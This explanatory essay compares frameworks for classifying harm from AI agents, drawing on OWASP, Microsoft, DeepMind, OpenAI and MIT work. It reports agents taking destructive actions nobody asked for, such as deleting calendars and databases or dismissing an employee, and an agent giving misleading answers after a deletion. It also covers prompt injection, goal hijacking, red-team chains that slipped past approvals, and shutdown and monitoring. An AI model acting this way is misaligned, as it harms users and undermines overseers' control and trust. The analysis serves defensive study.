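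OpenAI also tests whether models can complete coding tasks without overwriting the user's changes and data. Earlier models relied on extra instructions to be cautious, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when the test also required a correct result. The test environment is deliberately adversarial, so the scores probably understate how often these models avoid overwriting in normal use.

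### Being able to stop the agent

Shavit and colleagues call interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, crude but critical. They want users to be able to halt one kind of action, for example by revoking access to payment details, or to end the whole run. Stopping an agent should also stop any agents it has started. The agent should not be able to interfere with being stopped, and developers or deployers may need to make shutting down on request its highest priority. Shavit and colleagues allow for possible exceptions, such as an agent helping in a life-threatening emergency.

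Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause trouble. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who turns off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has invited only two, who now expect a meeting that may not take place. The researchers suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells those two people the agent has stopped. Longer and more complicated tasks need more complicated fallbacks, some of which may require a second agent.

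A user may be unwilling or unable to stop an agent that is doing harm, so Shavit and colleagues want the deployer and the owner of the chips or data centre to be able to stop it too. If these parties could have halted significant ongoing harm and did not, they might bear some of the responsibility, even if they had no part in designing the agent. To act in time, the owner of the hardware would need to know roughly what agents its machines were running, which creates a privacy problem that Shavit and colleagues acknowledge.

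An off switch helps against an unrequested action only if someone notices in time. The calendar agent may have needed just one tool call, and the emails followed automatically. Many of the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted left no chance to intervene either. In the virtual-machine incident, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when the user objected, but it had already run the destructive commands. A fallback, such as a prepared message saying that the cancellations were a mistake, might have helped the 40 clients more than an off switch, but someone would have had to foresee that kind of mistake.

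### Constraints, records, monitors and attribution

Deployers can also constrain an agent by forbidding some actions, requiring approval for those too important to get wrong, or making the agent pause periodically until a person reauthorises it. A ban on deleting calendars would have prevented the calendar incident, but it would also have removed a feature that some users want. Shavit and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might get round a ban by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. They also worry that users who face many requests may approve them too hastily.

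Making an agent's activity legible means showing the user what it did and, where possible, its reasoning. This can help a user spot an unrequested action while the task is running, but in the calendar case it would mostly have helped afterwards, by showing which calendar to restore and which clients to contact. However, Shavit and colleagues cite early evidence that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, and say that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to make something up.

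Automatic monitoring uses a second AI system to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's goals. The monitor works much faster than a person and could flag an odd deletion before it happens if the deployer makes the agent wait for the check. Using the same model for both jobs can double the running cost. The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses, so it might also mistake the client calendar for a duplicate.

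Attributability means that people can trace an agent's actions to someone, perhaps through an identifier for each agent. It mainly deters people who would otherwise misuse agents anonymously. In the calendar case, everyone already knows whose agent it was, but they still have to decide which of the companies should have prevented the deletion.

### What the practices leave out

Shavit and colleagues consider their seven practices insufficient even for present-day AI systems. None of the practices covers the cybersecurity needed to keep attackers from hijacking agents, although the researchers expect this to be a significant challenge.

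The paper also doesn't recommend techniques for training capable and user-aligned models, because those techniques were changing too quickly. This is a serious gap for unrequested actions. In the plane-ticket example, the developer's remedy is a more reliable and better user-aligned model, but none of the practices specifies how to build one or how good it must be, though setting defaults comes closest. The practices are more specific about what deployers and users should do, even though neither made the model that bought the ticket. A baseline built from these practices could therefore make deployers and users look more at fault than they are, because their neglect would be easier to show.

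### Classifying the event or dividing the blame

If incidents are classified by which parties could have prevented them, the plane ticket and the calendar deletion belong to the same class, because all four parties could have prevented either one. Most other incidents belong to that class too, since nearly every agent has a developer who could have trained it better, a deployer who could have restricted it and a user who could have done the job by hand. Taken literally, the scheme divides blame among the parties but hardly distinguishes one incident from another.

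Sorting by who could have prevented the harm would be more useful with an agreed baseline of precautions. If the baseline required deployers to confirm the deletion of shared data, the calendar case would be classed as a missing confirmation. A case in which the user had ignored a clear warning would go in another class. Companies could count the cases in each class and act on the results. But the classes describe what people failed to do, and the agent might have behaved identically in both cases. Anyone who wanted to know how often agents delete the wrong thing would have to add up cases from several classes.

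The scheme works less well for harm that occurs even though everyone followed the baseline, which will sometimes happen because testing and supervision won't catch every mistake. Shavit and colleagues want somebody to be accountable for such harm too, but comparing each party's conduct with the baseline cannot identify who. That would take another rule, such as making the deployer pay regardless of fault. They say they have no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

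They also say that their three roles are not meant to prescribe who is responsible, since this may depend on the setting. If a hospital uses an agent for medical diagnosis, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same kind of agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company. This view of responsibility is sensible, but it makes the taxonomy awkward, because the same wrong diagnosis would go under different headings in the two settings.

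Views of which harms are preventable also change over time. In 2023 few people would have blamed an airline for selling a ticket to an AI agent. Now that United has banned such bookings, a customer whose agent bought an unwanted ticket from another airline could ask why that airline hasn't done the same. Preventability therefore works better for deciding what to fix after someone has described what the agent did than for describing it.

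### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that browses the web and runs code for its user, divides risks in nearly the same way as the white paper. It lists prompt injections, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users. The category of mistakes is still broad, and includes buying the wrong product, revealing private data and failing to ask for confirmation.

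OpenAI lists two protections against mistakes: user confirmation and watch mode. Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Both protections depend on the user's attention. OpenAI lists six protections against prompt injection, several of which work without the user.

Of the seven practices, OpenAI has most clearly kept approval. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate. The rate for financial transactions was 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 on general confirmations and 0.98 on financial transactions, but the tests may have changed between the two models, so the figures don't show a trend. OpenAI now lets outside developers adjust the confirmation policy for their own products.

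ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would probably have stopped the plane ticket purchase. Constantin reports that users review each purchase by an agent and approve it with a check such as Face ID, which also creates a record of what they allowed. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents buy things on their own, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then have to prevent unwanted purchases through the limits they set, before knowing what the agent will try to buy.

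OpenAI also still uses constraints, monitoring and records. For persistent agents inside the company, it combines sandboxing with automatic review, agent identities and tools for observing what the agents do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its always-on agents, called dots, take an action. Attribution is looser for outside developers, since OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that they send an identifier for each user but doesn't require it. Users can also still interrupt ChatGPT agent, take over its browser or stop a task at any time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*.

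Default behaviour has changed more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, advertises agents that "find ways to help before you ask", so some unrequested steps are now part of what the customer is paying for. In one example, a dot notices that a recently bought television has become $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Users can also set their own rules, which leaves the agent less to guess but gives the user more to do.

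The GPT-5.6 card also classifies unrequested actions differently from the white paper. OpenAI tests for accidental destruction of data under model safety, but it reports the virtual-machine incident under misaligned behaviour, which it grades from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The grade depends on what the agent did and what the user would have thought of it, not on who could have prevented it.

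Users are still largely responsible for judging whether an agent suits the task. OpenAI advises them to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. It also warns on a help page for ChatGPT agent that its safeguards don't eliminate all risks. When ChatGPT agent launched in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "can't anticipate everything" and would warn users heavily, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*. Altman also cautioned against giving the agent more than "the minimum access required", because attackers could exploit the excess.

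## Sorting by excess permission

Altman's advice about minimum access is a version of the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that people and programs should get only the access their work requires. Security specialists mostly use the rule when setting up systems, but investigators can also use it to classify harm. They can set aside why an agent did something harmful and check whether its work required the ability to do it.

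The main argument for this approach is that investigators can always check what an agent was able to do, but often can't find out why it acted badly. Nobody may ever learn why the calendar agent mistook the client calendar for a duplicate. The two calendars may have had similar names, or the model may have misread a list, and asking the agent afterwards would not settle the question. But an administrator can confirm from the product's settings in a few minutes that the agent could delete a whole calendar without asking anyone.

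The administrator could also have checked before the incident. A restriction helps even against causes nobody has thought of. An agent that cannot delete calendars will not delete one because of a misunderstanding, a hidden instruction in an email or a flaw in its training. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says security teams should assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

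### OWASP's definition

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that makes damaging actions possible when a language model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The category covers both accidents and attacks, since common triggers include a badly written but harmless prompt, a weak model, a malicious user, and a tool or another agent that an attacker has compromised. The calendar agent's mistake fits the definition because it is an unexpected output from a model that performed poorly.

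OWASP traces the vulnerability to three roots, and a system can have more than one of them:

- **Excessive functionality:** A developer wants an agent to read documents but connects a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** A tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- **Excessive autonomy:** A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

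Functionality is what the tool offers the agent, while permissions are what the other system lets the tool do. An agent can use a tool to delete data only if the tool has a delete function and the account it uses has the right to delete. OWASP recommends restricting both, so that if a developer gets one wrong, the other still limits the agent.

OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer has chosen a tool that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. Any of three changes would prevent this: a tool that can only read email, a login that gives read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send". The same changes would stop the assistant from forwarding private messages to the wrong colleague by mistake, so the developer does not have to predict whether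 the harm will come from an attack or a mistake.

OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer. An agent that only has to write a file should get a tool that only writes files. Open-ended tools weaken the claim that an agent's abilities are always checkable, because an administrator can read a list of ten narrow functions but can't list every action that "run any command" allows. Coding agents usually need such a tool, so checking their abilities will often show only that they could have done almost anything on the machine.

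OWASP also recommends complete mediation, in which the system receiving a request checks it against security policy every time, rather than relying on the model to decide what is allowed. It lists logging and rate limits separately because they cannot prevent excessive agency, though they can reduce the damage.

OWASP's measure of excessive agency describes how an agent is set up, as a scale of autonomy does, so an agent can have excessive agency for years without harming anyone. But OWASP's measure draws finer distinctions because it compares the agent's powers with its job. An agent that deletes thousands of files a day has no excess functionality if its job is to delete files.

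### From eighth place to third

The number in each OWASP label gives the risk's rank. Excessive agency was eighth in the 2023 list, as *LLM08*, and sixth in the 2025 list. In August 2026 it rose to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's announcement also quotes Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the agent-security company Zenity, calling excessive agency "now number three". The three roots have not changed.

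The ranks largely reflect what practitioners worry about, and the definition covers attacks as well as accidents, so a higher rank does not mean that unrequested actions have become more common. Prompt injection is still first, although OWASP says it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public.

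The 2026 edition is the first to compare practitioners' views with a large body of incident data. Bargury says the views and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency. He has an interest in this result because his company sells protection against this kind of risk. But OWASP chose to publish his statement, and comparing opinions with incidents is better than relying on opinions alone.

In 2023 OWASP told developers to have a person approve every action before an agent takes it, but its 2025 entry asks for approval only of "high-impact" actions. The newer advice is more realistic but harder to apply. The calendar agent clearly lacked an approval that the 2023 wording required, but to reach the same conclusion under the 2025 wording, someone first has to decide whether deleting a calendar counts as high-impact.

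### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 security researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine the security of agents in more depth. None of the ten entries is called "excessive agency", but the idea remains as a principle behind the list. Zenity reports this principle as "Least Agency", meaning that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires.

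Two of the entries come closest to unrequested actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives their short definitions as they stood in the release candidate:

- **Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02):** "Agents misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control", which results in stolen data, unsafe operations, altered outputs or hijacked workflows.
- **Rogue Agents (ASI10):** "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals", collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows, "acting as autonomous insider threats". An insider threat is normally an employee who misuses legitimate access.

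Taken literally, neither definition covers the calendar agent, because nobody manipulated its prompt and it was neither compromised nor malicious. Other descriptions of tool misuse are broader. Sotiropoulos notes that an agent with the right permissions can use legitimate tools in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, includes ambiguous instructions and flawed planning among the causes of tool misuse, so the calendar deletion would count under its description.

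Excess permission is an awkward way to sort harm, because tool misuse can occur when an agent has exactly the permissions it should. Kumar and colleagues, who used the list to index their incident registry, record tool misuse when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges". They record a rogue agent when it behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. The calendar agent arguably did both, since it was allowed to edit the client calendar but had no instruction to remove it. Their index allows several codes for one incident, so they could record both.

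OWASP files Replit's deletion of a production database under Rogue Agents, an entry that Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". But the security company Adversa AI files a closely matching case, in which an agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, under tool misuse. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Jha and colleagues (2026) leave Rogue Agents out of their study of a coding agent on a single system because they think the category requires an agent that operates undetected across an environment for some time.

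Choosing between the two entries can depend on what the agent was trying to do. Sotiropoulos considers it important that Replit's agent gave misleading answers after the deletion. Snyk says that the Rogue Agents entry concerns an agent's loss of "behavioral integrity" once its conduct has begun to drift, not the intrusion that may have started the drift. It adds that each of such an agent's actions can look reasonable in isolation. These concerns are sensible, but an investigator cannot check for them on a settings page. Separating misuse from drift requires diagnosing the agent, which the permission-based approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

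The list has other limits as a classification. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test, but criticises them for stopping at ten risks, giving little detail on how attacks appear and being hard to connect to particular controls. Cisco was introducing its own framework, but the point about detail is fair, because a company that recorded every accidental deletion as ASI02 would count them together with deliberate data theft.

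### Microsoft's grid

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* is more detailed and, unlike OWASP's lists, covers safety separately. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published it in April 2025 for the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It draws on their own tests, reviews by other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside developers, and it classifies 27 failure modes in two ways.

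Microsoft defines a security failure as one that causes a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agentic system. Roughly, information leaks out, something stops working, or somebody alters the system improperly. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society. Microsoft also separates novel failures, which are unique to agentic systems, from existing ones, which people had already observed in other AI systems but which matter more in agents.

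| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 failure modes, such as loss of organisational knowledge | 6 failure modes, such as agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 failure modes, such as hallucinations | 10 failure modes, such as memory poisoning |

Bryan and colleagues list excessive agency among the existing security failures. They define it differently from OWASP, as a case where an agent has too little scoping and direction and so makes decisions or takes actions "beyond what is expected of the agent". Their definition covers an event as well as a weakness in the setup, and it comes close to the definition of an unrequested action. Of the ten existing security failures, only excessive agency and loss of data provenance (losing track of where data came from) have examples in which nobody exploits the system.

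### Three accidents in three cells

Three of the examples that Bryan and colleagues give are accidents in which an agent takes a drastic step that nobody asked for.

In the first, a manager asks an agent for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent has access to every function of the human resources (HR) system. It decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes the termination without consulting the manager.

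Another agent works on a database. While discussing one user's record, a person tells the agent to "get rid of it", meaning the record. The agent deletes the entire table.

The last agent manages a database and has to make sure new entries go in. When storage runs low, it deletes all the existing entries to make room.

The table shows how Microsoft classifies each accident. The right-hand column applies OWASP's three root causes to the same facts, though OWASP has not classified these accidents itself.

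| Accident | Microsoft's category | Likely excess under OWASP's roots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent dismisses an employee | Excessive agency (existing, security) | Functionality, permissions and autonomy |
| Agent deletes a table instead of a record | Misinterpretation of instructions (existing, safety) | Autonomy, perhaps functionality |
| Agent deletes old entries to fit new ones | Prioritization leading to user safety issues (novel, safety) | Autonomy, perhaps permissions |

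OWASP's entry would cover all three accidents, because in each one the agent could do something drastic without confirmation. Microsoft puts them in three different cells, which is hard to justify from the cells' definitions.

The division between safety and security seems inconsistent. Deleting a table makes data unavailable, and Microsoft's definition of security includes availability, yet both deletions count as safety failures. Dismissing an employee harms a person, which sounds like a safety failure, but it counts as a security failure. One defence of the first choice is that the definition refers to the agentic system, which may not include the database. A defence of the second is that a false termination damages the integrity of HR records, but anyone who accepts this has to explain why emptying a database doesn't damage integrity too.

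The division between novel and existing failures has a similar problem. Misinterpretation did exist before agents, since a chatbot can misread an instruction, and OWASP had already named excessive agency in 2023 for language-model applications in general. The third accident is supposedly novel because only a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue an objective can sacrifice other things to that objective. That seems right, but a chatbot without tools cannot dismiss anyone either. The two entries differ mainly in whether the problem already had a name.

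A better justification for the three categories is that they suggest different repairs. The HR agent needs narrower access. The second agent needs to understand instructions better, or to ask what "it" refers to. The third needs a rule that existing data matters more than its assignment. OWASP's single heading hides these differences. A company that only took away the third agent's right to delete might never find out that the agent puts its objective ahead of everything else. The agent might then behave just as badly with its remaining tools, for instance by filling another team's storage.

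So Microsoft's categories explain what went wrong reasonably well, and the cells add little. The cells could even mislead a company whose safety and security teams keep separate records. The security team would see one dismissal, the safety team would see two deletions, and neither would notice that agents had three times taken drastic steps without asking.

Bryan and colleagues offer another way to group these accidents. They list the effects of failures separately from the failures themselves, and one effect is "agent misalignment", in which an agent deviates towards a purpose its user or creator did not want. They say this can happen innocently, through problems with data or models, or because of an attack. All three accidents could count as misalignment. However, they don't list it among the effects of the prioritization failure, where it seems most apt, and they don't assign any effects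 to existing failures.

The calendar case could fit at least three categories in the grid. It resembles excessive agency because the agent went beyond what the office manager expected. It might be a misinterpretation if the agent misunderstood what counts as a duplicate. If the agent understood the request but wrongly concluded that the two calendars were the same, it could be a hallucination, which Bryan and colleagues define as incorrect information that an agent presents as fact. Excessive agency is the safest choice for an investigator who has only the settings and a record of the deletion, because the other two depend on what happened inside the model.

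### The 2026 additions

In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories to the taxonomy:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** A plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** An attacker's instructions look like part of the task but redirect the agent to a different goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** A compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
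- **Computer-use visual attack:** Hidden text or images on a screen carry instructions that a person would not notice.
- **Session context contamination:** An adversary introduces information early in a session that biases the agent's later steps.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, or a similar system.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** An agent reveals how it works, for example its tools or the rules that decide when it asks for approval.

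The first six all involve an adversary or a compromised component. The seventh, capability disclosure, can happen without either, because an agent may reveal its tools to any user who asks, even one who is merely curious. Microsoft's concern is that this information helps attackers later, which is a different kind of harm from deleting a calendar. None of the seven covers an accident like the calendar case.

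Microsoft's method probably explains this. The company based the first version partly on interviews and on thinking through how agents might fail, while the additions reflect 12 months of red teaming. Red teamers act as attackers, so they mostly find ways to attack. Their results are good evidence about which attacks work, but they provide very little evidence about how often agents cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Microsoft describes the revision as an addition to the taxonomy, so the three accident categories from 2025 presumably still apply.

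The red team got past human approval through chains of steps in which no single step clearly needed review, although the combined result did. An agent could also produce such a chain by accident. If the calendar agent had removed the client meetings one at a time, each deletion might have looked too minor to check. Microsoft's new advice on approvals, which includes matching them to how reversible an action is, might help with both attacks and accidents.

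Other organisations have also shifted the emphasis towards attackers when adopting these ideas. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, guidance from Google, describes the danger as a model with overly broad permissions that someone can trick into harmful actions. A developer who read only that summary might not think of accidents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre stays closer to OWASP's definition and warns about an agent that "is tricked or makes a mistake". The broader wording has no drawback, because least privilege limits the damage in both cases.

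### When the permission was proper

The main objection to sorting harm by excess permission is that an agent can cause harm with permissions it ought to have. The calendar agent had legitimate edit rights, and it needed them because removing duplicates means deleting entries. Complete mediation would not have prevented the harm either, because the calendar service would have checked the request, found that the office manager was allowed to edit the client calendar, and let the deletion through.

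Someone who takes the security view could answer that the agent still had a function it didn't need. The office manager asked it to remove duplicate meetings, so it could have done the job with a tool that deletes single meetings but not whole calendars. With the narrower tool, the agent might have cancelled a few client meetings before anyone noticed, but it could not have removed every client meeting in one step.

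The strength of this answer depends on whether "needed" refers to the task or to the product. OWASP compares functions with the "intended operation of the system", and a general calendar assistant is presumably meant to delete calendars for users who want that. If a product instead set new permissions for every task, some person or program would have to work out from each request what the agent will need, and could misjudge the request just as the agent did. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to balance limits on an agent's tools and data against the value of free access to them.

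A system can also define a permission too broadly. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes one in which a privilege allows unsafe, unintended actions "even when it is assigned to the correct entity". Edit rights on the client calendar may be an example, because they allow someone both to correct the time of a meeting and to delete a calendar in a way that emails 40 people. On this view, the office manager was the right person to have the permission, but the calendar service had included too much in it. The emails are easy to miss, since a list of the agent's permissions would show that it could delete calendars but might not show that the service notifies every guest.

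OWASP can reply more directly that the agent had too much autonomy. Its example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without confirmation, which is nearly identical to the calendar case. The agent was allowed to delete things, but it should have got the office manager's agreement before deleting a whole calendar. This answers the objection without adding anything to the framework, because autonomy has been one of OWASP's three root causes since 2023.

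The reply weakens the original argument for the security view. An administrator can easily check whether the product asked for confirmation, but has to judge whether it should have, because OWASP's entry gives examples of high-impact actions without a test for identifying them. Deleting a calendar might not seem high-impact if the company can restore it within 30 days. It looks much more serious to someone who knows about the emails, but a developer might not have known about them when deciding which actions needed approval.

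Excessive autonomy is also a very broad category. Agents usually take unrequested actions without anyone's approval, so investigators could blame a missing confirmation for almost all of them. The dismissal, both database deletions and the calendar case would qualify. The category is useful to a developer, who could prevent these four kinds of accident by adding one confirmation step, but less useful to anyone who wants to know what kinds of accident agents cause.

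Rate limits avoid some of these difficulties because they don't require anyone to identify the dangerous action in advance. Suppose the calendar service had sent no more than ten cancellations an hour. If the office manager had noticed the mistake within the first hour and stopped the rest, at least 30 of the 40 clients would not have received one. But the limit would have to be in the calendar service, which sent the emails, because restrictions on the agent's own email tool would have made no difference.

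Finally, excess permission cannot account for a mistake that a person approves. Suppose the calendar agent had a narrow set of tools and proper edit rights, and asked the office manager to confirm that the client calendar was a duplicate. If the manager was busy and agreed, the 40 clients would still have received their cancellations. The agent would have made the same mistake about the calendar, but none of OWASP's three root causes would clearly apply.

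## Sorting by what the agent knew or intended

An office manager who mistakenly approves deleting a calendar has usually relied on the agent's statement that it is a duplicate. The remedy depends on whether the agent had any reason to doubt that statement. If the agent was simply wrong, the company needs a more capable agent or one with better information. If it knew that clients were using the calendar, a more capable agent could be worse, because it would be better at getting misleading requests approved.

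The company would also learn less from testing a defiant agent. An agent that confuses calendars will probably do so in a test that contains similar calendars, but one that knowingly defies its developers may behave well whenever it expects someone to be watching. Classifying harm by what the agent knew or intended is therefore useful in practice, because error and defiance need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety strategy largely on this distinction.

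### DeepMind's four risk areas

The strategy is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The risk areas themselves apply to any AI system. Shah and colleagues define them by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, because those features determine which protections will work:

- **Misuse:** The user intentionally instructs the system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
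- **Misalignment:** The system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". It might give confident answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** The system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
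- **Structural risks:** Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. People might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI.

Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, so they are not a categorisation. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. That would be both misalignment and misuse, and Shah and colleagues would combine the remedies for each.

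The calendar case is either misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the agent knew. It is not misuse, because the office manager meant no harm, and it is not structural, because one confirmation step would probably have prevented it. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing misalignment with better oversight during training, backed up by monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. A company would be unlikely to take those measures for an agent that had only misread a list.

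### Why mistakes get little attention

The paper gives mistakes only one short section, because it focuses on severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues doubt that a mistake alone would cause such an incident, mainly because a mistake involves no adversary. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, has helped make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop an attack should also stop an accident.

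They see two likely exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might develop something dangerous without realising it, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risks.

They list four remedies for mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and using shields. A shield checks each action before it takes effect. For example, one kept an AI-controlled data-centre cooling system within safe limits. In a calendar product, a shield could block any deletion that would email more than ten outsiders.

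This reasoning is persuasive for catastrophes but not for office software, because few companies apply safety engineering of that standard to a calendar clean-up. Qu and colleagues' tests of coding agents also suggest that smaller mistakes are common. Shah and colleagues themselves expect mistakes to become more harmful as systems become more agentic, partly because an agent may lack context that a person would have. For example, doctors often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records can miss it. Their paper gives mistakes a low priority based on how much harm each one is likely to do, not how often they happen.

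### What counts as knowing

"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning in this scheme. Under the paper's more precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the system's designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple model that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it.

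An extrinsic reason comes from the surroundings. For example, if a system has not been told that someone is at a funeral and tells them a joke about death, the joke is a mistake.

A system can therefore be misaligned without deceiving anyone. Shah and colleagues include lending systems biased against minority groups, an assistant that tends to agree with the user, and a stock-trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate.

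The calendar agent's case depends largely on the list of calendars it read. If nothing in the list distinguished the client calendar from a duplicate, the reason for the harm was extrinsic and the deletion was a mistake. If the list showed 40 guests from outside the company, the agent had the information it needed to tell them apart, and the explanation has to include something about the model. An investigator can check the list, so this part of the definition is easier to apply than it sounds.

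Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, but a lack of capability is a property of the system, just as a bias is. A model too weak to use the guest list has a flaw that its designers would not endorse either. They clearly mean to count harm caused by weakness as a mistake, but their definition of intrinsic reasons doesn't explain why.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

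Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository by extracting risks from published frameworks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). In the March 2026 version of their paper, they count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first release contained about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The repository classifies risks by cause and by subject, with subjects divided into 7 domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

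The causal taxonomy, which classifies risks by cause, has three parts. Slattery and colleagues had enough information to apply it to 1,480 of the risks.

| Part | Levels and their shares |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

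A risk is intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. "Other" covers descriptions that don't make the intent clear.

As originally described, the calendar deletion is an unintentional risk caused by AI after deployment. That combination accounts for 14% of the risks, compared with 5% for intentional harm by a deployed AI system. These figures reflect which risks people include in their frameworks, not how often those risks occur, but they suggest that accidents by AI systems receive more attention in the wider literature than in DeepMind's strategy.

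The test is whether the outcome was expected, so a side effect that an agent foresaw but didn't want would presumably count as intentional. It is less clear whose expectations matter. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. It is also debatable whether the entity in the calendar case is the AI or the human, since a human decided to let the agent delete things without asking. Slattery and colleagues accept that assigning risks to humans or AI simplifies cases in which both contribute.

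The classification by subject has two subdomains for an unrequested action, 7.1 ("AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values") and 7.3 ("Lack of capability or robustness"). The description of 7.1 covers any system that acts in conflict with its users' goals, as the calendar agent did, although the title suggests an agent with aims of its own. The description of 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, which better fits an agent that confused two calendars.

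Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that the initiative files each incident under a single risk domain, even though many span several. The calendar case fits both subdomains, and both belong to AI system safety, so a count by domain would include it wherever it was filed, but a count by subdomain could miss it. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would sort risks consistently.

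Words about motives can also mislead when people turn the repository into working documents. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) uses it to build a governance framework and includes an example risk register for a healthcare agent. There, "covert data exfiltration" refers to an agent that inadvertently leaks patient data in a summary, and "multi-agent collusion" refers to two agents that unintentionally authorise a prescription without the required oversight. A manager who saw only the names would probably think the agents had acted deliberately.

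### Recording cause, failure and harm separately

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by recording several facts about an incident instead of choosing one label. *AgentDoG* has three axes for this:

- **Risk source** is where the danger came from, such as a malicious user, a misleading web page or the agent itself.
- **Failure mode** is how the agent behaved.
- **Real-world harm** is the resulting damage, such as financial loss or injury.

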